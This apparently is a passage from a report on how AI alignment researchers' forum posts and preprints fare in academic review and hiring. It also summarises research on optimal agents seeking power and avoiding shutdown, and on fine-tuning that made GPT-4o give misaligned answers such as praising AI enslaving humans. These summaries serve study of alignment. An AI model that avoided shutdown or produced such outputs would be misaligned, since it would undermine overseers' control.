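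Where professors earned their doctorates matters in hiring well beyond computing. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 295,089 tenured and tenure-track professors who worked at 368 US universities between 2011 and 2020. Of the professors with US doctorates, 80 per cent had trained at 20.4 per cent of the universities, and 13.8 per cent had trained at just five (Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford). In mathematics and computing, only 13 per cent of professors worked at a more prestigious university than the one that awarded their doctorate.

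Computer science is even more concentrated at the top. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, report that 18 of the 205 departments had trained half of the field's professors. These shares do not measure an individual graduate's odds, since a department can supply many professors partly because it awards many doctorates. Still, an alignment researcher with a doctorate from one of the 18 keeps an advantage in academic hiring even after years of forum posting.

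Co-authors seem to matter too. In *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks*, Dies, Liu and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tried to predict which new computer science professors would start at a top-ten US department. Their data covered 1,974 people who got their first post between 2010 and 2020, and they tested the predictions on appointments from 2018 onwards. Adding data on who had written papers with whom improved the predictions by about 7 per cent over using doctoral department and publication record alone. The gain shrank when they also counted less selective departments as successes.

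Dies and colleagues treat co-authors as a rough guide to who might write a candidate's recommendation letters. Commenting on a forum post does not make a professor a co-author, so someone who publishes only on forums may lack academic referees as well as papers. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026), a study of authorship in computer science, also found that the 158,870 first-time authors who wrote with an established computer scientist had higher retention on all three measures than the 15,331 who wrote only with other newcomers. Part of the difference is probably due to selection, because established researchers choose whom to work with.

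Dies and colleagues ranked departments with CSRankings, a popular website that scores them only on papers at selected leading conferences. A new professor's preprints and forum posts don't raise that score, so departments that care about it have a reason to prefer candidates with conference papers.

### Offers among applicants

Studies of professors leave out everyone who applied but was not hired. *A survey-based analysis of the academic job market* (Fernandes, Sarabipour and colleagues, 2020) instead uses 317 survey replies from applicants in the 2018–19 hiring season. Sarvenaz Sarabipour presented this survey at DORA's webinar, where she also reported the views of 15 committee members. They had filled in a separate questionnaire, which the team sent to its own professional contacts.

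About 85 per cent of the applicants worked in the life sciences or related fields. The median applicant had 13 publications, six as first author, and sent 15 applications. In total, the applicants sent 7,644 applications and received 359 offers, or about one for every 21.

| Applicant's record | Link with the share of applications that led to an offer |
|---|---|
| First-author paper in *Cell*, *Nature* or *Science* | Higher: a median of 11%, against 2% without one |
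| Total citations | Higher |
| Grant that moves with the researcher to a first faculty job | Higher |
| Total publications | No significant link |
| First-author publications | No significant link |
| Preprints | Not among the twelve features compared |

Some applicants said that preprints had helped them show productivity before a journal accepted the work. This is weak evidence, because the team did not compare these applicants' offers with those of applicants without preprints.

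Even together, the measured features predicted offers poorly. The best statistical model correctly classified 69.6 per cent of applicants as having an offer or not, and a simpler decision-tree model did so for about 59 per cent. Guessing that everyone had an offer would have been right for 58 per cent.

Several of the same researchers repeated the exercise with 449 biologists who applied between 2019 and 2022 (Flynn, Kozik and colleagues, 2024, *An updated and expanded characterization of the biological sciences academic job market*). Their method drops variables that add little predictive power. The predictors they list as linked to an offer include the number of applications, seniority and age, but no count of papers or citations.

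Papers could look unimportant in these surveys because nearly everyone had plenty of them. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that publication counts no longer distinguish applicants above a threshold, and an applicant with no reviewed papers is presumably far below it. The samples also overrepresent successful people. More than half of the respondents to the first survey had an offer, while the team cites research suggesting that fewer than 23 per cent of people with doctorates ever get a tenure-track post.

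### New appointments in 2025 and 2026

The best recent figures for computing come from the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, part of its annual survey of North American departments. In 2025 the departments that replied tried to fill 388 assistant professorships and filled 303. They reported where 218 new assistant professors came from.

| Previous position | Share of new assistant professors |
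|---|---|
| Recent postdoctoral post | 38% |
| Another university | 34% |
| New doctorate | 17% |
| Industry | About 11% (the remainder) |

About nine in ten therefore came directly from universities. The association has no category for non-profits or independent research, so an alignment researcher living on grants would have to be counted under industry or left out. The figures don't measure how hard it is to enter from outside, because nobody counted how many outsiders applied. They suggest that a postdoctoral post is the most common way in. Departments gave the origins of 76 new postdoctoral researchers, and 57 of them had just finished their doctorates, so someone five years past a doctorate may find even this step difficult.

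The job market has also worsened for everyone. Among the 89 departments that reported every year, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6 per cent in 2025, while the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* shows a 16.1 per cent rise in computer science doctorates. A University of Chicago news item describes hiring freezes at many leading departments in 2024–25. Departments told the association they planned to have 11.5 per cent more assistant professors the following year, though they may not get the money. A forum author whom every department rejected in 2025 might have done better with the same record two years earlier.

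AI researchers have probably suffered less than others. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) studied US computer science professors of Chinese descent, who make up a large part of the profession, and found that nearly half of those appointed in 2024 worked on AI.

The association does not report how many papers new professors had. No one seems to have published figures on how many top-conference papers people appointed in machine learning in 2025 or 2026 had, or how many of them had only preprints. As a rough comparison, NeurIPS alone accepted nearly 14 main-track papers in 2025 for each of the 388 assistant professorships across all of computing. Many of those papers have authors who already hold permanent jobs or live on other continents, but a department looking for a machine learning professor can evidently choose among people who have several reviewed papers.

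For AI safety, the only hiring data are scattered advertisements. In January 2026 UC Berkeley advertised a one-year post for an assistant research scientist in AI safety at its Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, with an extension if performance and funding allowed. The University of Oxford's *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026) offered between £35,681 and £39,424 a year for a post ending in October 2027. British research assistant posts often don't require a doctorate, so a job like this may be the easiest for an independent researcher to get.

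Tenure-track advertisements tended to use related terms. The University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence (Tenure Track)* (2025) sought expertise in trustworthiness, explainability or fairness, and the University of Georgia's *Hiring Tenure Track Assistant Professor Positions* included a position in AI security. Four advertisements are too few to show a pattern, but they fit universities' usual practice of funding short contracts on a named topic from project grants and describing permanent jobs more broadly. A year at Berkeley or Oxford would still give an independent researcher academic co-authors and referees.

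### The doctorate as a rival explanation

These hiring studies provide almost no evidence about people without doctorates. Way and colleagues included only professors with doctorates, and Fernandes and colleagues defined a faculty applicant as somebody with a PhD. Of the professors Wapman and colleagues examined, 92.7 per cent had a doctorate. Professors without one were most common in the arts. They made up 67 per cent of theatre professors but only 1 per cent of social science professors. The share in computing is probably much closer to that in the social sciences.

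Many independent alignment researchers have neither a doctorate nor a reviewed paper, so a low hiring rate among them does not by itself show that publishing on forums hurt their chances. Suppose 20 of 100 forum authors have doctorates, compared with 95 of 100 conference authors. Suppose universities hire a fifth of the applicants with doctorates, wherever they published, and none of the others. They would then hire four of the forum authors and 19 of the conference authors, almost five times as many, even though where people published had no effect.

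To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare four groups.

| | Reviewed papers | Only forum posts and preprints |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctorate** | Ordinary academic applicants | Alignment researchers who left university after a doctorate |
| **No doctorate** | Mostly staff of AI companies | Many independent alignment researchers |

Comparing the two groups with doctorates would show how much reviewed papers help people who already meet the formal requirement. Comparing people with and without doctorates who have similar publications would show how much the degree matters. Enough people outside universities should have reviewed papers for this second comparison, since industry researchers contribute to more than 45 per cent of AI conference publications (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026). However, holding publications constant would miss part of the doctorate's value, because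 most people learn to write papers and meet their first co-authors while earning one.

The comparison should include only people who applied for academic jobs, because many alignment researchers never do. It would also have to match applicants on field, doctoral university and years since the degree. Ideally, experts would score each person's best work without knowing where it had appeared, since people who get papers accepted may do better research.

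None of the hiring studies above made this comparison, and their data would not allow it. The studies of professors include no rejected applicants. The applicant surveys did not ask about forum posts, and nearly all the biologists and others they covered had doctorates. Wapman and colleagues also labelled professors as new hires only if they had earned their degree within four years of their first recorded faculty job, as they explained in an *Author Correction* (2023). Somebody who spent six years on safety grants after a doctorate and then became a professor would count in their totals but not among the new hires.

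Nobody seems to have made the comparison for alignment researchers either, and there may be too few of them to make it. A study would need about 200 people with doctorates in each publishing group to detect a fall in the hiring rate from 20 to 10 per cent at the usual levels of significance and power. The whole Alignment Forum had fewer members than that in 2021, and many of them had probably never applied for a university job. Researchers could more realistically follow a few dozen people and interview them about their applications, which might reveal a very large effect but would miss a moderate one.

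For someone without a doctorate, earning one would also take much longer than filling a gap in publications. At 1,800 hours a year, a five-year doctorate takes 9,000 hours, 20 times the 450 hours needed to convert three forum posts at the old rate. The student could write a thesis on alignment and publish papers from it, but would probably have to live on a stipend well below a safety salary. That sacrifice tends to grow with age and family commitments. A researcher who took a safety grant instead of starting a doctorate at 23 could therefore be locked in by 33, even if they had published every paper at NeurIPS.

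## Forum and preprint work that went through academic review

No dataset follows alignment researchers through academic hiring, but anyone can trace some of their best-known works from a first post or preprint to a journal, a conference or a rejection. If the lock-in argument is right, turning posts and preprints into academic publications should have been slow, and academic reviewers should have objected to habits the forums tolerate. This is mostly true of the theoretical work, but experimental work got through review much more easily.

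### One decision theory, two papers

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about how a rational agent should choose. It descends from theories that two early LessWrong authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, developed from 2009. Its academic rivals are causal decision theory, under which an agent should pick the action with the best effects, and evidential decision theory, under which it should pick the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome.

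The theories disagree when somebody can predict the agent. Imagine two transparent boxes. The left box holds $1,000. The right box holds $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the right box alone. An agent who follows FDT asks what would have happened if FDT had recommended taking both. The predictor would have foreseen this and left the right box empty. The agent therefore takes only the right box, and agents like this usually get $1 million.

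Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, wrote a paper on the theory with Ben Levinstein, a decision theorist at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) announced it that March, before a talk at an academic workshop on formal epistemology. The Journal of Philosophy had accepted a revised version by November 2019. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) appeared there the following May, 38 months after the paper was first posted.

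Yudkowsky and Soares set out the theory at greater length that October in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), without an academic co-author. A philosophy journal rejected the paper. Referees' reports are normally confidential, but one referee, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, published much of his on his blog to explain why well-known figures from outside academia had trouble getting their work considered in his field.

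Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's "Functional Decision Theory" for a philosophy journal and, as he recounts in *On Functional Decision Theory*, recommended letting them resubmit it after major revisions. The editors rejected it because it had already been through one round of revisions and still had serious problems. Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong, but says he did not fault the paper for that, since published papers rarely convince him either. He expects a philosophy paper to make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its claims with coherent arguments, and he thought this one did only the first.

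| Schwarz's complaint | What a revision would have needed |
|---|---|
| The text wavers between treating FDT as a form of causal decision theory and as a rival to it | One consistent definition, which Schwarz supplied |
| It does not explain how to reason from a mathematically false supposition | A new theory |
| It claims that a standard theorem supporting causal decision theory carries over to FDT | A proof, or no claim |
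| It says that FDT "outperforms" its rivals, which depends on how one measures success | A neutral measure, or a weaker claim |
| It omits similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier | Some reading and a comparison |
| Its criticism of the rival theories is mostly unoriginal, and partly mistaken | Cuts, and answers to those theories' defenders |

The false supposition is the hardest of these to fix. What FDT recommends in a given decision problem is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers, so an agent who asks what would follow if it recommended something else is supposing something impossible. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, but there any conclusion follows from the false assumption. Schwarz pointed out that, by that standard, if FDT had recommended taking both boxes, the right-hand box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

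Levinstein and Soares faced the same difficulty. In their 2017 abstract, they admitted that a full account of FDT would need a theory of such suppositions, which nobody had, but a leading journal accepted the paper anyway. The published abstract omits this admission and shortens "fatal counterexamples" to the two rival theories to "counterexamples". Whether or not a referee asked for it, dropping "fatal" removes the kind of claim Schwarz objected to in the other paper, since many philosophers still defend both theories.

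Levinstein's training is the obvious explanation for the different outcomes, because a decision theorist would know what other decision theorists expect, but the evidence for it is only suggestive. The papers also differ in scope, and good papers can easily be rejected, since Schwarz puts acceptance rates at highly ranked philosophy journals below 5 per cent. He thought that Yudkowsky and Soares could probably have published their paper after a few more rounds of review. That is a favourable verdict for two authors without academic posts in philosophy, but they can't list it on a CV.

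LessWrong commenters also disagreed about the rejection. In the discussion under *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, one argued that academic philosophers can hardly recognise an assumption the theory denies, namely that how an agent came to be in a situation is irrelevant to what it should do there. Another was annoyed that Schwarz raised points already answered in articles on Arbital, a website associated with Yudkowsky. A third replied that the strongest defence in the thread was not in the paper, so it was too early to blame the failure on philosophers' rigidity. The third commenter seems right, because referees judge the manuscript and can't credit it for answers on a website that decision theorists don't read.

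In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong. He observed that many people in the rationalist community took the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not and had said little about it in public. Schwarz and MacAskill both put detailed, unpaid criticism online, which is more attention than many journal articles get. That attention improved the theory's standing on the forums more than its authors' standing in philosophy.

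### What Open Philanthropy's reviewers said about MIRI

Open Philanthropy, a private funder, produced a fuller record of academic reactions. Before its 2016 grant decision, it asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months and received five. Two of the funder's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were outside reviewers. The funder concluded that, apart from one paper, the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. It had considered granting $1.5 million a year for two years but awarded $500,000.

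Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains reviews of one conference paper and two preprints. In the conference paper, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a computer system that can reason about its own proofs, which might matter for software that has to check its own updates. The preprint "Inductive Coherence" is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi. The other preprint, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", is about learning from answers that arrive later and later.

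| Paper | Outside reviewers on how hard it would be to match | Their main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection in a proof system (conference, 2015) | About 20 people in the world could start at once, and would need well under a year | No worked application yet |
| Inductive Coherence (preprint, 2016) | No estimate | Unclear why these properties are the right ones; far too slow to compute |
| Unbounded delays (preprint, 2016) | One said a couple of weeks for an expert, plus a month or two to write it up correctly; the other said a day or two for a good graduate student | Errors in the proofs; unrealistic assumptions |

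One reviewer found that a key step failed in the main proof of the paper on delays. The proof used a probability bound that holds only for a number fixed in advance, but the number in the proof depended on chance. The reviewer suspected that the argument could be repaired with considerable effort. Forum readers sometimes find such errors too, but this reviewer had been asked to look for them and worked through the lemmas one by one.

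David Manheim had feared that much forum work would fail review because it duplicated research its authors had not read. The reviewers' comments only partly support this. They listed relevant papers that MIRI had missed or misdescribed, and one would have asked for a comparison with work on learning languages that goes back to the 1960s. But none of them said that the results were already known, and one was not aware of anyone working on anything quite like "Inductive Coherence". Their usual complaint was that they could not see why the questions mattered, and a computer science department might well say the same about this work in a job application.

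The reviews also show how an idea can lose credit by circulating early. Fallenstein had proposed a technique called parametric model polymorphism some time before the conference paper. One of the funder's advisers noted that the technique had not appeared in peer-reviewed work, was unsure whether it counted as a contribution of the paper, and decided not to treat it as one. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that it had passed peer review for a 2014 conference on artificial general intelligence. He could not have given that reply if the technique had appeared only in a forum post.

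Soares also agreed that "Inductive Coherence" lacked natural examples and that neither preprint was particularly compelling on its own. MIRI found them interesting because the obvious methods in the two papers were incompatible, and attempts to combine them had led to a much more general result called logical induction. He called MIRI's problems "an awkward fit for academia" and gave this as one reason to study them in a non-profit. Before the reviews, MIRI had predicted that readers without time for long discussions would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made progress.

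That prediction makes the verdict hard to use as a test of MIRI's ideas, but it describes academic evaluation accurately. Hiring committees and referees read papers quickly, one at a time, and usually without having met the author. Logical induction did later pass academic review. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues presented a short version in 2017 at TARK, a reviewed conference on reasoning about knowledge.

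The three papers are a skewed sample. Open Philanthropy had asked for work that favoured newer staff, and MIRI staff later objected that the review had left out the one paper they had written for an academic audience. The conference paper and the preprints are therefore only loosely comparable. Kumar was a major contributor to the proof system used in the conference paper, so he was writing for a community he already belonged to, and the conference had reviewed the paper before Open Philanthropy's readers saw it.

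### Turner's theorems on power

Alex Turner, whose posts the Long-Term Future Fund counted in his favour in 2019, turned a theoretical idea from the forums into a paper at a top conference. Prasad Tadepalli, his doctoral adviser at Oregon State University, was a co-author. Alignment researchers had long argued informally that AI systems with very different goals would all try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. Turner wanted to prove a version of this claim, and in December 2019 he posted *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* together with a preprint.

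He used Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, says how much the agent cares about later rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state *s* as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

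Here *R* is a reward function drawn at random, and *V\** is the maximum discounted reward an agent can collect from *s* under *R*. Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for being in *s*, which the agent cannot influence. The fraction turns the total into an average per step. A state has high power if an agent starting there can do well under many goals.

Turner's post illustrates this with an agent that can eat candy, which ends the game, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Each of the three outcomes has a random reward between 0 and 1. Two of the three require waiting, so for a patient agent, waiting is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. If one outcome is being switched off and thousands of others require staying on, the same reasoning implies that most reward functions favour staying on.

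The original post claimed that optimal agents tend to seek power in general, but Turner had misread the result behind this claim. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, and Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, pointed this out, and Turner corrected the post. The general claim is false. For example, in one small environment, with rewards drawn from a skewed distribution and a suitable discount rate, about 91 per cent of reward functions favour the path with fewer options.

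Turner then spent several hundred hours over about a year extending the theorems and rewriting the paper. By July 2021 he no longer needed to assume that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. The final theorems rely on symmetry. If one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything the other action leads to, and more, then any reward function that favours the smaller region can be matched with a rearranged one that favours the larger. Most reward functions therefore favour the larger region.

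Turner and colleagues presented the paper as a spotlight at NeurIPS in December 2021, two years after the first posting. The several hundred hours of work far exceed the 150 that Manheim's estimates suggest for a conversion, though much of that time went into new mathematics. Forum readers did some of the work of peer review by catching a false theorem-level claim early. An early version had claimed that far-sighted agents would usually acquire resources, and a later one presented this only as a conjecture. One commenter also objected that the paper dealt mainly with an agent's avoidance of shutdown and should not be cited as proof of the wider argument.

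Turner came to think the result had little relevance to alignment. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, he called maximising an objective an unnatural frame for the properties that alignment needs. In May 2023 he added a note to the top of his post saying that its narrow claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it misrepresents the role of rewards in training. The NeurIPS paper is as useful on a CV as it was before, because reviewers judged its theorems new and well supported, and an author's later doubts about their importance do not change that.

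### Grokking, from post to conference in nine months

Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum's work on grokking moved much faster. Grokking is when a model suddenly improves on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples. Researchers at OpenAI had reported it but could not explain it. In August 2022 Nanda and Lieberum posted an analysis on the Alignment Forum. They trained a very small network of the kind used in language models to add two numbers modulo 113 (so that 112 + 2 gives 1), then worked out from its weights how it did so.

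The network had learned to represent each number as a point on a wave. To add *a* and *b* it used the school identity

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

for a handful of frequencies *w*. For each possible answer *c* it then computed a score that depends on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). At the correct answer the waves for all the frequencies peak together, while at wrong answers they mostly cancel.

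ICLR's deadline fell about six weeks after the post. The conference paper, "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability", has three more authors, including Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley. It adds measurements that any reader can repeat. The team removed the few important frequencies from the network's calculation, or kept only those, and tracked how the errors changed during training. The wave method developed gradually while performance on new examples was still poor. The sudden improvement came later, as the network lost what it had memorised. ICLR accepted the paper in January 2023 and placed it in the top quarter of accepted papers.

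The post already contained the training runs and a mechanism that reviewers could test, so turning it into a paper mostly meant making the claim more precise and measuring it. Nanda had recently left Anthropic and was working independently when he started, which makes this the clearest example of work that began outside an institution and later entered the academic literature. But he had learned the methods at Anthropic, and few independent newcomers would be as well prepared.

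### Ideas that academics took from the forums

Other posts influenced academic research without going through review. In August 2020, the pseudonymous LessWrong author nostalgebraist described the "logit lens". A language model processes text in successive layers, then converts the last layer's output into scores for each possible next word. Nostalgebraist applied that conversion to the intermediate layers of GPT-2 and found that the model's best guess often took shape well before the last layer.

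Researchers adopted the method widely. Nora Belrose and colleagues cited the post in 2023 when they built the tuned lens, an improved version that corrects for the original's unreliability on some models. Chris Wendler and colleagues used the original in a paper at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing, to test whether multilingual models work internally in English. Because these citations are to a web page written under a pseudonym, the author could claim them in a job application only by giving up the pseudonym, and a committee would still see that the cited work is a blog post.

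Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law got a little further. His LessWrong post of December 2017 distinguished four ways in which a measure can fail once people optimise for it:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also selects for luck and measurement error.
- Extremal: the link between measure and goal breaks down at unusual values.
- Causal: someone pushes up the measure, which was correlated with the goal but did not cause it.
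- Adversarial: other people learn what the measure is and game it.

In March 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant posted an expanded version on arXiv, with Manheim as first author. Manheim estimated that this conversion took about 100 hours. It remained a preprint, but it gave other researchers something conventional to cite. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton discussed all four categories in their ICML 2023 paper on what happens when models over-optimise a learned reward. Manheim extended the scheme to systems with several agents in a 2019 journal article, so he has a reviewed publication on the subject, while Garrabrant, who devised the taxonomy, has the post and the preprint.

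"Simulators", a long LessWrong post that the pseudonymous author janus published in September 2022, received credit in yet another way. Janus argued that a language model is closer to a simulator that can produce many different characters than to a single agent with beliefs and aims, and that people should ask about the character without confusing it with the system behind it.

Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who also works at Google DeepMind, developed a closely related view with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who had been writing about language models in these terms outside academia since 2021. They posted "Role play with large language models" as a preprint in May 2023, and Nature published it that November. The paper describes a chatbot as playing a part, and uses this to explain why it can seem to deceive people or want to survive, without attributing human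 motives to the software. It cites "Simulators".

The Nature article is an excellent publication for an academic CV, and the credit goes to its three named authors. It is a perspective, a format for arguing a view, which suited a conceptual idea much better than the main track of a machine learning conference would have. Invitations and acceptances for perspectives probably depend more than usual on the authors' standing, and Shanahan had decades of publications on AI and philosophy. An unknown forum author would have been very unlikely to publish this way alone.

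### Emergent misalignment

By 2025 some safety researchers outside universities no longer needed these detours. That February, Jan Betley and Owain Evans of Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, posted a preprint with colleagues on what they called emergent misalignment. The team trained GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. About 20 per cent of its answers to a set of selected open-ended questions were misaligned, such as praise for the idea of AI enslaving humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers.

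They also trained a control model on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as a class on computer security. That model did not become misaligned, which suggests the implied intention mattered more than the code. Machine learning reviewers usually ask for control experiments like this, and the team had them ready at the start.

ICML's submission deadline had passed a few weeks before the preprint appeared, so the paper was already under review while forum readers and journalists discussed the result. ICML accepted the paper, and the team presented it there in July. Nature published a revised version in January 2026, 11 months after the preprint, under the plainer title "Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment". Posting informally did not hurt the team, because they had written the work as a conference paper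 from the beginning.

### What helped

The table compares the works by their main content and by whether an author held a university affiliation.

| Work | Main content | University co-author | Academic outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating Death in Damascus | Philosophical argument | Yes | Journal of Philosophy |
| Functional Decision Theory | Philosophical argument | No | Rejected by a journal |
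| Reflection in a proof system | Software and proofs | Yes | Conference |
| Inductive Coherence; unbounded delays | Theorems | No | Preprints |
| Power-seeking | Theorems | Yes | NeurIPS |
| Grokking | Experiments | Yes | ICLR |
| Goodhart taxonomy | Concepts | No | Preprint |
| Role play | Philosophical argument | Yes | Nature |
| Emergent misalignment | Experiments | Yes | ICML and Nature |

Reviewed venues accepted all the works discussed here that have a university co-author and none of the others. This is weak evidence that a co-author helps, because these are well-known works that make a good contrast, and academics may join projects that would have succeeded anyway. There are also exceptions among the minor works, such as the 2014 conference paper on model polymorphism, which Fallenstein and Soares wrote at MIRI. Still, the reviews suggest how a co-author could help. Schwarz and the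 outside readers of MIRI's preprints complained about missing literature, unclear motivation and overstated claims, and somebody who regularly referees papers in the field would notice these problems in a draft.

The main advantage of experiments was speed. Nanda and Lieberum took nine months to get from post to conference, and the emergent misalignment team took five to get from preprint to conference, compared with 24 months for Turner's theorems and 38 for Levinstein and Soares. Philosophy journals are slow, which explains part of the gap. But an experimenter can also answer a sceptical reviewer with another measurement, while Yudkowsky and Soares would have needed a theory that nobody had to answer theirs.

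Rewriting helped when it changed the claim. Turner weakened his general claim and proved it under clear conditions, and Nanda's team added measurements. Manheim and Garrabrant's rewrite made the taxonomy citable, but it still had no experiments or theorems for a machine learning reviewer to assess. This evidence suggests that a forum author who wants an academic record would do better to choose one post with a testable claim and work with a co-author who publishes in the right venue than to rewrite all their old posts alone.

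These histories exclude nearly everything the forums produced. Kirchner and colleagues had counted 2,138 Alignment Forum posts by March 2022, and most of them left no academic trace. Suppose authors convert 5 per cent of posts, choosing the ones most like papers, and reviewers accept 60 per cent of those but would accept only 10 per cent of the rest. The success rate among converted posts would be 60 per cent, but if every post were submitted, the rate would be 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 10, or 12.5 per cent.

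Some rejections are also easier to find than others. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so alignment papers that failed there can be found with some effort. Philosophy journals keep their reviews private, and the rejection of *Functional Decision Theory* is known only because a referee made it public. Rejected theoretical work is therefore probably more common than the public record suggests.

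A random sample of old forum posts would let a researcher estimate how often they become reviewed papers. If 10 of 200 had done so, the true share would probably be between about 3 and 9 per cent. To find out whether the other 190 could have passed review, the researcher would have to commission academic reviews of some of them, as Open Philanthropy did for MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy needed eight outside reviewers for a handful of papers and had trouble finding even one person qualified to assess the best of them.

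## Where alignment researchers have moved

Researchers who publish peer-reviewed papers do not necessarily work at universities. Jan Betley and Owain Evans, for example, published in Nature from a non-profit. To tell whether informal publishing limits where people can work, we need to look at where they went, and most of the evidence on that comes from a single training programme.

### What MATS reports about its alumni

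MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers for about three months, mainly in Berkeley and London. It began in the winter of 2021–22 and counted 446 past fellows by early 2026. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, who reviewed the winter 2023–24 programme for MATS, estimated that the whole field then had about 500 technical researchers, so alumni must make up a large part of it by now. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026, and MATS made roughly 120 offers.

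The programme has published three main sets of figures on what its alumni did next.

| Alumni counted | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 72 people from the first four programmes (2024) | Voluntary survey, 46% response | 49% working or interning in alignment, 29% doing alignment research independently |
| 106 people from the fourth programme onwards (2025) | Voluntary survey | About 64% had published since MATS, about 33% at a leading conference |
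| Everyone who finished before 2025 | MATS's own count | 80% working on AI safety or security, 10% co-founders of safety start-ups |

The percentages in the second row combine the results that MATS gives separately for nine groups of alumni. Its staff treated blank answers as "no", which lowers the figures, but they warn that successful alumni were more likely to reply, which raises them. The third row comes from an advertisement for new applicants, in which MATS does not say what counts as working on AI safety.

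Even so, most people who go through MATS stay in AI safety, and the first and third rows agree well. In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent of respondents were doing some kind of alignment work. If everyone who didn't respond had left the field, the true share would have been about 36 per cent, and a later count of all alumni could hardly have reached 80 per cent.

The figures don't show how many alumni started a doctorate, took a university job or joined a government. The 2024 categories describe the kind of work, not the employer, so a doctoral student and an Anthropic employee could both tick "working on alignment". The 2025 survey recorded whether people worked in academia or government, but MATS gives no share for either. The survey's "frontier lab" column, which should mean the companies building the most advanced models, is unusable. It includes every respondent in the newest group, yet 94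 per cent of them also count as working at an AI safety organisation.

In 2024, a few respondents described their careers in comments. One MATS alumnus had started graduate school at Oxford and was continuing research from the programme. Another had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. A third was a postdoctoral researcher working on subjects unrelated to alignment, but thought about alignment in their spare time. A fourth was pausing a doctorate to join Anthropic.

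These comments show that people early in their careers can go from safety training into a doctorate and continue the same research. The postdoctoral researcher's case is less encouraging. That person had a university job but had to give up their research topic for it, which a simple count of people in academia would not show.

### Safety employers want papers too

The alumni figures suggest that people who plan to stay in the field have reason to write more than forum posts, even if safety funders are happy with those. In the 2024 survey, 68 per cent had published alignment research during or since the programme, and the most common form was a LessWrong post, at 45 per cent. Conference papers seem to come later. In the 2025 survey, 20 of the 43 respondents from the fourth to sixth programmes had a paper at a leading conference, compared with 15 of the 63 from the seventh and eighth, some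 of whom had only just finished.

MATS's main programme may be too short for scholars to produce a paper, but MATS also offers an extension of several months. In its review of the spring 2024 extension, MATS wrote that most scholars had only begun to build momentum in the first ten weeks and were far from publishable results. Many said they produced legible work only during the extension. Someone who leaves after the main programme probably has a forum post, some code and a reference.

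Rocket and colleagues report that mentors judged 77 per cent of the 56 scholars they evaluated in the winter of 2023–24 capable of writing a first-author paper for a top conference. Of the ten people from that programme who answered the 2025 survey, seven had a paper at a leading conference, though not necessarily as first author. This is consistent with the mentors' judgement, but only ten of the cohort's 63 members replied, and the most successful were the most likely to do so.

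The scholars themselves were more worried. At the end of the programme, more than 60 per cent called their publication record an obstacle to a successful career in alignment. The question was not about universities, so these people saw their lack of papers as a problem within the safety field. Their worry about funding had also grown during the programme.

In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd argued that safety employers have money and jobs but struggle to find people good enough to justify the time it takes to manage them. In his view, an applicant needs technical skill, references from people the employer trusts, and a finished piece of work with their name on it, such as a conference paper or a preprint that people are discussing.

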